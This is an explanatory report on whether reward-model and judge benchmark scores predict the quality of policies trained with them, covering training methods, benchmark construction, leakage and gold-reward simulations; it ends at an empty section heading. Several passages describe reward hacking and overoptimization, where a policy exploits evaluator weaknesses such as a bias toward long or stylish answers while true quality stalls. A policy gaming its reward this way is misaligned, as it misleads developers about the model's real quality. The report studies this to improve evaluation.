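# Whether reward model and judge benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy

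## What reward models and judges do, and what it means to test them

Reward models and language-model judges are AI systems that grade the output of other AI systems. Developers use them after a language model has learned to predict text, to help make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. This work can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, more than people can read, so an automatic grader replaces a human one. Public benchmarks rank the graders by how often their verdicts match labels from people or answer keys. A developer who picks the top-ranked grader expects to get a better model, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether this happens.

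The model being improved is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and it generates text by sampling from this distribution. Two responses sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and some are better than others. Improving the policy means making the better responses more likely.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually start from an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and train the result on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A *judge* is a language model that takes grading instructions and either one response to rate or two to compare, then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Researchers who fine-tune a model for judging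 often call it a generative reward model. "Evaluator" covers both reward models and judges.

### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, slightly simplified, a reward model $r$ gives response $y_1$ to prompt $x$ this probability of being the better of two:

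$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two responses score 3 and 2, the probability that the first is preferred is about 0.73. It is about 0.98 for scores of 3 and −1, and 0.5 for equal scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labeled preferences as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

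Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73. Training therefore doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

### Three uses of the same four scores

Suppose a policy produces four answers to the question "Why does the Moon always show the same face to Earth?" Answer A correctly explains that the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit of Earth. B is also correct but rambles. C explains the phases of the Moon instead, and D claims that the Moon does not rotate. A reward model scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1.

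*Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Here n is 4 and the user sees A. The policy's weights don't change; the gain comes from extra computation for each question. The order of B, C and D doesn't affect the result as long as they all score below A.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, does change the weights, and it learns from a fixed list of pairs. In its original form it needs no separate reward model, because people can label the pairs. A reward model enters when developers use it to do the labeling. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did so with 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training of this kind.) They took the top-scoring response as "chosen" and drew the "rejected" one at a random rank.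 With the Moon answers, that recipe might yield the pair A over C. DPO then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the policy it started from, $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected responses, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a new quantity in the place of the score: how much more probable the response has become since training began. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to C. The scores 3 and 0 appear nowhere in it. A pair four points apart starts with the same weight as a pair a tenth of a point apart, and B and D drop out altogether.

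*Online reinforcement learning* uses the numerical scores themselves. The policy answers a prompt, the evaluator scores the answers, the weights change a little, and the changed policy answers the next prompt. Each response has an *advantage*, meaning its score minus some baseline, and the update raises or lowers the response's probability in proportion to it. Methods differ mainly in the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt, so A's advantage is 3 − (2 + 0 − 1)/3, or 2.67. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) typically trains a second network to predict the score and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also clips the update, so once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction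 in the favored direction, often 20%, moving it further in that step brings no more gain.

| Answer | Score | Best-of-4 | DPO (one possible pair) | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | returned | chosen | +2.67 | +1.26 |
| B | 2 | discarded | unused | +1.33 | +0.63 |
| C | 0 | discarded | rejected | −1.33 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | discarded | unused | −2.67 | −1.26 |

Online training usually carries a brake. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases their scores for long enough can reach overoptimization, where the score still climbs while true quality stalls or falls. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy and maximize

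$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's current probability and its probability at the start. A response that has become four times as probable contributes log 4, about 1.39. At $\beta = 0.05$, the setting Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, the penalty subtracts 0.07 points of reward for that response, which is small compared with the gap between A and B. At $\beta = 1$, it would subtract more than that gap. The penalty also helps the policy keep abilities from earlier training, though Lambert notes that it has become less common in training for reasoning.

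If the four scores shrank to 0.03, 0.02, 0 and −0.01, their order would not change, so best-of-4 would still return A and DPO would still train on the same pair. The RLOO advantages, however, would shrink a hundredfold, while the KL penalty would stay the same size. GRPO would undo the shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) build their theory on the difference between the usual test of a reward model, which measures only the ranking, and online training, which also depends on how widely the scores spread. They call this spread reward variance.

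When a judge compares answers two at a time, its verdicts must be converted into rewards before they can be used in online training. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes one method, in which the judge runs a tournament among the responses to a prompt and eliminates each response after two losses. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the winner down to 0. The Moon answers would earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however much worse D was than C.

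### Testing the evaluator

*Meta-evaluation* means testing the evaluator. The tester collects prompts with responses whose relative quality is already known, or at least agreed on, and checks whether the evaluator's judgments match. The most common measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the evaluator gives the better response the higher score, where random guessing would get 50%. Some tests compare one correct response with three wrong ones and count how often the evaluator ranks the correct one first, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

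The Moon example shows why such a figure may not settle how useful an evaluator is. Four answers make six pairs. Suppose a panel of astronomers agrees with the reward model on every pair but one, ranking B above A because B, though rambling, includes a detail they value. Suppose instead that they agree about A and B but put D above C. Accuracy is five out of six in both cases. In the first case, best-of-4 returns the wrong answer, and the DPO recipe produces a backward pair whenever it draws B as the rejected response. In the second, neither use suffers, because A is selected and is the chosen response in every pair. Some error enters online training in both cases. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes accuracy on the same grounds for policy-gradient training (the family that includes PPO, RLOO and GRPO), because it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, though some do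 no damage and a few even help.

Frick and colleagues say the gold standard for testing an evaluator is to train a policy with it and measure how good the policy is, but they consider this too expensive for everyday use. To check their own new benchmark this way, they generated 128,000 responses, trained nine models (one for each reward model) and collected 12,190 human votes over six days. They could not afford to train more models. Malik and colleagues were able to test 113 reward models with best-of-n because they could generate 16 responses per prompt once and have every reward model score the same text. PPO needs a separate training run for each reward model, and they tested 17 that way. A benchmark that reliably predicted the results of such tests would let a laboratory compare dozens of candidate reward models in the time one training run takes, and discard the bad ones before training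 policies with them.

### What counts as a better policy

A proxy has to predict something, and researchers do not all measure the same thing when they speak of a policy's quality.

Human votes are the most direct measure of a chatbot's quality. Frick and colleagues put their nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into a rating for each model, just as it turns labeled pairs into scores for responses. Votes are slow to gather, and they reflect whatever visitors like, including an agreeable style.

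Tasks with checkable answers avoid that. A mathematics problem has a known solution, a program passes or fails its tests, and a short script can confirm that a reply contains no letter "u". Malik and colleagues judged their PPO-trained policies mostly this way, by the average over nine standard tasks. Such tasks leave out qualities that a script can't check, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. How policy quality is measured can therefore change how well a benchmark appears to predict it. Frick and colleagues found that agreement with human preferences predicted the later human votes better than correctness on checkable problems did, and they note that people don't always prefer the correct answer.

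The third option is to have another model grade the policy. This is cheap and works on open-ended prompts, but it is somewhat circular. If the grader shares a weakness with the training evaluator, such as a bias toward long answers, it will give the policy higher scores for exploiting that weakness. *EnGRICH* guards against the most obvious form of this problem by using final evaluators that are independent of the reward models used in training. Simulation studies use a variant in which the scores of a strong model, the *gold reward*, are defined as the true quality.

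### The question as a correlation

Studies usually report the link between test score and policy quality as a correlation coefficient, commonly Pearson's or Spearman's. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a graph of the two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it measures how closely the order of the evaluators by test score matches their order by policy quality. It equals 1 whenever the two orders are the same, even if the points don't fall on a straight line.

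Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients can differ. Suppose five reward models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a benchmark, and the policies trained with them score 50, 60, 60.1, 60.2 and 60.3. Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is about 0.72. Whichever coefficient the benchmark's makers reported, a developer choosing among the top four reward models would gain almost nothing from the benchmark, because the policies' scores differ by at most 0.3 points.

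The question is whether evaluators with higher test scores also tend to produce better results, and for which of the three uses. Answering it requires testing a set of evaluators, then putting each to the same use with the same starting policy, prompts and settings, so that only the evaluator differs, and measuring the quality of the result. For best-of-n, the result is the unchanged policy together with the selection step.

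How well benchmark scores predict policy quality seems to depend on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark and best-of-n results, but a much weaker relation for PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' tastes, reports a lower Spearman correlation for best-of-n (0.26) than for PPO (0.37), though both are weak. The same doubt applies to judges. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar scores on three benchmarks. Each judge supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following.

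## How the leaderboards and human-agreement tests are built

Two evaluators can earn the same benchmark score and still behave differently in training, because the score covers only the comparisons in the benchmark. The benchmark's makers choose the prompts, the models that write the responses, the size of the quality gap between responses, and the people or answer keys used to determine which response is better. During policy training, an evaluator mostly compares responses from a single policy, which tend to be similar in style and quality, and benchmarks vary in how closely they imitate these comparisons.

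### RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, built the first public benchmark for reward models largely out of existing datasets. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) uses questions from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of open-ended conversation. In 100 of these pairs the responses come from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model.
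- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists mostly of trick pairs, in which the rejected response reads well but often answers a slightly different question.
- Safety (740 pairs) favors refusals of dangerous requests, but 250 of its prompts are harmless and merely contain alarming words. There the chosen response is the one that helps.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct programs against buggy ones, and human-written solutions to mathematics problems against a model's failed attempts.

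The overall figure averages pairwise accuracy over the categories, together with a fifth one made of older preference data, which counts half.

Some of these pairs are easy for reasons that have little to do with judging quality. An evaluator that has learned to recognize GPT-4's style will choose its response over Alpaca 7B's every time, and one that can tell human-written from machine-written mathematics may never need to check a proof. Neither skill helps when all the responses come from one policy. Lambert and colleagues wrote that a crucial next step was to find out whether RewardBench scores correlate with usefulness in RLHF, and that experiments with best-of-n sampling and PPO were underway.

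### Subtle errors and misleading style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to keep style from giving away the right response in *RM-Bench*. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response in each pair, except for harmful requests, where it wrote the refusal and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the dangerous answer. For chat questions, the team prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a good answer, and human annotators checked the result. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, using unit tests or the answer key to tell which was which.

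They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of the time, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all nine but only 46.6% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

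One of their items concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The scores come from a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence that explains the cat as an illustration of superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The "entanglement" sentence plus a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

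The reward model ranks the first two responses correctly, by a margin of 0.01 points. If a policy had produced all three responses, best-of-n sampling would return the third because the reward model scores it highest.

### Real prompts and repeated sampling

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 scenarios that call for helpfulness and 12 that call for avoiding harm. The team collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 rate each one on a five-point scale. They used the ratings to form more than 18,000 pairs, leaving out those more than 2.5 points apart. They also used them to build lists in which an evaluator must rank one winner above every loser. The lists are much harder than the pairs, with GPT-4o getting 81.5% on the helpfulness pairs and 63.9% on the lists.

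The weak point of RMB is its labels, which come from GPT-4. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. GPT-4o ranked first overall, and labels from GPT-4 may favor closely related models.

Frick and colleagues avoided model-made labels in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two halves. The human preference half contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors, who compared responses from 20 leading chatbots in more than 121 languages. The evaluator has to pick the response that the visitor picked. Most pairs come from two different models, so this half tests whether the evaluator can predict people's preferences between models more than whether it can rank responses from a single model.

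The correctness half is closer to training. Frick and colleagues took questions from five established, automatically marked tests of general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each of four models answered its own random selection of up to 500 questions per test, 32 times per question. The team generally dropped a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right, because such questions give an evaluator little to choose between. That left 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model. A developer who runs best-of-32 sampling also chooses among 32 responses from one model. Frick and colleagues compute pairwise accuracy and several best-of-k metrics from the data.

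Sampling from one model doesn't remove every shortcut. In the accuracy table, a baseline that favors the longer response gets 31% on the programming questions. Always choosing the shorter one would therefore get about 69%, better than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the table. An evaluator could do well by favoring short programs, and a policy trained with it might learn to write them.

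### RewardBench 2

In 2025, Malik and colleagues on the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) team that maintains RewardBench released a harder successor. They wanted prompts that no evaluator had seen, so they drew about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 tests that developers commonly use to evaluate policies. Most of the responses come from 20 models, and people wrote a few. In five of the six domains, an evaluator must rank one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

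| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Top-ranked model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements, often deep in the text | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The answer is incorrect | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for refusal | 96.7 |
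| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right, so this domain has its own scoring rule | 81.2 |

In one Focus item, the user wants the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The correct response gives those reasons, while the wrong ones discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

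The labels vary in quality. A script can verify the rules in the instruction-following domain, and the team checked every mathematics item by hand. In the factuality domain, a response counts as accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agree on the label, and people only spot-checked the results. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so one more correct answer raises it more in a smaller domain, by 0.10 points in instruction following compared with 0.03 in Focus.

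Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires an evaluator to rank the correct response above three wrong ones. An evaluator that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9 cubed) if its mistakes were independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same prompts, so the format probably lowers scores by less than 17 points, but the 20-point drop still overstates how much harder the questions are.

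Malik and colleagues also compared each model's scores on the two versions of the benchmark. The scores correlated closely among reward models they had trained themselves, but less closely among other developers' models. The team took this as a hint that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. However, the outside models also come from more varied training recipes, which could weaken the correlation without any such tuning.

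In the benchmark results that Malik and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the top score is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable general model used as a judge, scores 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5%. The order changes by domain. In mathematics, Gemini scores 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%, so a developer training a policy for mathematics would have reason to ignore the overall ranking. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In August 2026, a Stanford database with results for 188 models on the benchmark still marked it as not saturated, meaning that scores had room to rise.

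*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison of judges, evaluates 21 judges with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, using about 50,000 pairs from 17 public sources that include both preference data and correctness tests. On average, the judges agreed with the reference labels on 66.5% of the held-out pairs. The disagreements come from both judges' mistakes and labels on which reasonable people would differ.

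### Agreement with human raters

The standard test for a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human raters.

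Both figures leave out ties. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where chance is 33%. Leaving ties out makes unreliable judges look better. GPT-3.5 agreed with Chatbot Arena votes almost as often as GPT-4 did when ties were excluded (83% against 87%), but clearly less often when they were included (54% against 64%). A developer can drop contradictory verdicts when building a DPO dataset, but not in online training, where every response needs a reward.

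Agreement also depends on which chatbots are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots were similar in quality, rising to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Responses from a single policy are probably closer to the similar-quality case, so a judge with 85% agreement on mixed pairs may agree with people less often in training.

A preference comparison can reward an answer that contains an error, as in a pair of answers published by Zheng and colleagues. The user asks for three examples of how daily life changes when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B repeats itself and gives no real examples. Vicuna-13B gives three, on interest rates, inflation and employment, and explains each. GPT-4 rates Vicuna's answer as better and calls it accurate, and most people would probably prefer it too. But the answer includes the claim that the purchases may raise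 mortgage rates, when buying bonds normally lowers interest rates. Although Vicuna's answer is the better one, a reward model trained on such pairs would learn to reward its error along with its structure.

Human disagreement also limits how high an evaluator can legitimately score. In MT-Bench, two raters agree on 81% of pairs. If every pair were equally contentious, about 89% of raters would side with the majority on each, so a perfect evaluator that always predicted the majority choice would match a single rater's vote that often. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match only 81% of the time. The ceiling lies between those figures. GPT-4's 85% falls in that range, so it can exceed the agreement between two people by being less idiosyncratic than either, without having better judgment.

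The ceiling is lower on older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues put it at 60 to 70%, which is one reason they gave those datasets half weight. Disagreement can also be over priorities rather than facts. Cao and colleagues picked 21 pairs of responses on which judges had split and showed them to seven people, who agreed on the better response only 57.6% of the time but agreed 92.8% of the time on narrower questions, such as which response was more specific. A wrong verdict on such a pair may mean only that the evaluator's priorities differ from those of the person who labeled it.

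### JudgeBench and objective correctness

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) based *JudgeBench* on correctness rather than human preference because raters under time pressure can't reliably check a difficult proof or program. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The two responses in each pair look alike because the same model wrote both. Correct responses average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones 561, so preferring longer responses doesn't help a judge.

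With a simple prompt, GPT-4o got 50.9% on these pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 80.9% at its highest setting. Specialized reward models got between 59% and 64%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.3% on pairs built from GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% on pairs built from its own. Models seem to struggle to detect the kinds of mistakes they make themselves, which matters when a developer uses a closely related model to judge a policy.

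Scores for judges and reward models on JudgeBench are not quite comparable. The benchmark gives a judge each pair in both orders and counts the pair as wrong if the verdicts conflict. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pass about 25% of pairs, while a reward model with random scores would pass 50%, because the order doesn't affect its scores. JudgeLM-7B, an early judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 60% of pairs and scored 25.1%. The benchmark is also small. At a score of 80%, sampling error alone is about four points either way, so JudgeBench can't separate evaluators two or three points apart.

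### Saturation, leakage and reused prompts

Starling-RM-34B was the leading model when Ai2 announced *RewardBench*, and it scores 81.4% in Lambert and colleagues' table. By July 2025 the record was 97.8%. This close to the maximum, the remaining differences between scores may reflect mislabeled items more than skill. When Zhou and colleagues had three annotators relabel a sample of RewardBench pairs, the annotators agreed with the original labels on only 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs. An evaluator that scores 97.8% may be better than the annotators at spotting errors, but it may also have learned patterns in the benchmark that are unrelated to quality.

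A version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 40 million pairs, beat earlier reward models on seven leaderboards at once, with gains from 86% to 96% on RM-Bench and from 74% to 89% on RMB. Wang (2025) was suspicious of these results in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The developers had not released the training data and had not trained a policy with the model to see whether it helped.

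Wang tested indirectly for leakage, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters but left the answers intact. Four other Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The record holder fell 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, which put it below a model from the same family trained on 14 million fewer pairs. Its drop amounts to 21 of the 154 questions, compared with seven to nine for the others. Wang considers this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. The record holder clearly relied more on the format than the others did, but it could have learned the format from similar data rather than from JudgeBench itself.

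An earlier Skywork dataset accidentally overlapped with RewardBench. The team later removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the benchmark, but this kind of filter misses paraphrases. Tan and colleagues suspect that leakage also contributed to the 97% that the best reward models scored on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, because many developers train on the dataset that the mathematics problems came from.

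High scores can also reflect consistent differences between right and wrong answers, which appear in the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used. After the team fitted weights to the judges' assessments of qualities such as clarity and detail, several judges matched the labels almost perfectly. An evaluator trained on enough similar data could learn the same pattern. A score of 96% on RM-Bench may therefore partly reflect a stylistic shortcut, even though Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark to defeat such shortcuts.

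Besides leakage, which inflates benchmark scores, reused prompts can inflate the correlation between those scores and policy performance. Frick and colleagues took the mathematics questions in PPE from a test called MATH, and Liu and colleagues used the same source. Developers also use MATH to evaluate policies. A reward model that was trained on MATH problems and their solutions can recognize correct answers both in the benchmark and when it selects among a policy's answers to MATH. The benchmark will then seem to predict the policy's performance, even if the reward model is useless on new problems.

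RewardBench 2 uses unseen prompts to guard against leakage, but this protection weakens with time because the data are public. Wang would prefer some benchmarks to keep their data secret. Frick and colleagues can rebuild the human preference half of their benchmark from new Chatbot Arena votes whenever the old ones have leaked. But the new votes would reflect a different mix of chatbots and tastes, so scores from before and after the change would not measure exactly the same thing.

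## Simulations in which the true reward is known

During training, a policy writes responses that no benchmark contains. To learn whether a higher-scoring evaluator leads to a better policy, researchers need to know how good those responses are, but people can't rate enough of them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, needed about 35 million scores for the best-of-n half of one experiment.

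In these simulations, researchers choose one reward model as the gold reward and define its scores as true quality. They use other reward models, called proxies, to select responses or train policies, then grade the results with the gold reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this method in 2022 to study overoptimization, and it is still common. The gold model should be more capable than the proxies, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but used GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model for proxies of 2.8 and 3 billion.

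A simulation can show whether agreement with the gold reward on a test set predicts how well a policy scores on the gold reward. Whether the gold reward resembles human judgment is a separate question, and *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that it can. The study replaced crowdworkers with 13 simulated annotators, at $6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of the human price. It ranked eleven training methods once in simulation and once with real human feedback. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that other developers had trained.

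The match between simulated and human feedback depended on imitating human inconsistency. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65% against 66%), but training on its labels gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially for overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues came closer to the human results by varying the simulated annotators and flipping 25% of their preferences at random.

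### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

In October 2024, seven months after the first RewardBench, Wen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 pairs and made ten versions of the training data, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a different share of pairs each time, including 0% and 15%. They then trained a reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

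Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs on which it and the gold model score the same response higher. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimized it with each reward model, separately using best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. They used the 2,733 distinct RewardBench prompts for both the accuracy test and the policy test.

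Gold scores from different reward models are on different scales, so the team needed a measure that would allow comparison. Their *normalized drop ratio* is

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized with the gold reward itself under the same settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy trained on the gold reward reaches 3.0, and the one trained on the proxy reaches 2.5. The ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, so the proxy delivered three quarters of the possible gain. If the proxy's policy had dropped to 0.8, the ratio would be −0.1. Higher is better, although Wen and colleagues call the quantity a measure of "policy regret", which suggests the opposite.

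Accuracy can't completely determine this ratio. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, B agrees with A on the same 80%, so accuracy is the same whichever model is used as the true reward. The ratio can change when the two are swapped, and Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry in their results.

| Link between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
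| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Kendall's coefficient is the easiest to translate into a choice between two reward models. It is the share of comparisons in which two orderings agree minus the share in which they disagree. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.656 means that the more accurate of two proxies produced the better policy about 83% of the time, and 0.465 means about 73%. Mean reciprocal rank applies when a developer simply picks the most accurate proxy. It is the average of a score that is 1 when that proxy's policy is the best, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on. Picking one of nine proxies at random would average about 0.31. The most accurate proxy scored clearly higher than that, but its policy was often not the best.

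Reward models with similar accuracy produced widely different ratios and different degrees of overoptimization, so accuracy was a poor guide for choosing between models with close scores.

The size of the gap between best-of-n and PPO is less certain than three decimal places imply. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with the same reward models and several KL penalties. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. It was 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with a penalty of 0.1. The two no-penalty results differ by 0.13, almost as much as best-of-n and PPO differ in the main experiment. Still, all the PPO correlations are below the 0.753 for best-of-n, and the researchers attribute this difference to best-of-n being a more stable and local way to optimize.

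### Which test pairs predict the policy

The accuracy figure depends on the test pairs, and Wen and colleagues varied these while leaving the reward models and policies alone.

One might expect on-policy responses to make the best test, because they are what the evaluator will have to score. With best-of-n, a test made of the policy's own responses had a correlation of 0.644, the lowest of the four models they sampled from and well below the 0.753 for RewardBench's original mixture. With PPO, it had the highest correlation, 0.648, but the margin over the original mixture (0.610) was within the variation between repeated samples. On-policy responses gave no consistent gain. (Razin and colleagues, who also used a gold reward, report on-policy and off-policy accuracy separately.)

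The quality of the responses mattered more than their origin. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold score and built tests from different parts of the ranking. The tests that best predicted best-of-n results paired a middling chosen response with a poor rejected one, while those that best predicted PPO results paired a top-ranked chosen response with a middling rejected one. The team attributes this to PPO pushing the policy further, toward responses the gold model ranks high, so that mistakes near the top matter more. That is plausible for PPO but less so for best-of-n, since picking one response out of 1,280 also depends on the top of the ranking.

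The prompts mattered too. For each category, the next table shows how well accuracy in that category predicted the gain, compared with accuracy in whichever other category predicted it best.

| Category in which the policy is tested | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: best other category | PPO: same category | PPO: best other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (Chat Hard) | 0.349 | 0.611 (Safety) |
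| Chat Hard | 0.682 | 0.655 (Safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (Safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (Safety) |
| Math | 0.610 | 0.343 (Chat Hard) | 0.145 | 0.313 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (Chat Hard) | 0.533 | 0.521 (Chat Hard) |

A reward model's accuracy on mathematics predicts the gain in mathematics from best-of-n far better than its accuracy in any other category, but it predicts almost nothing about the gain from PPO, even in mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reason is interference between prompts. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one set of weights on all of them, so a reward model's mistakes on chat prompts can change how the policy answers a mathematics problem.

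They also had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, rewording them or replacing them with new ones from the same category. The correlation with best-of-n results held up fairly well when GPT-4o only reworded the prompts. The Spearman correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the rewritten share grew. Real benchmarks rarely share prompts with the training run, so 0.610 may be too high an estimate for PPO. Using more responses per prompt strengthened the correlation in most of their comparisons.

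### Random flips and systematic errors

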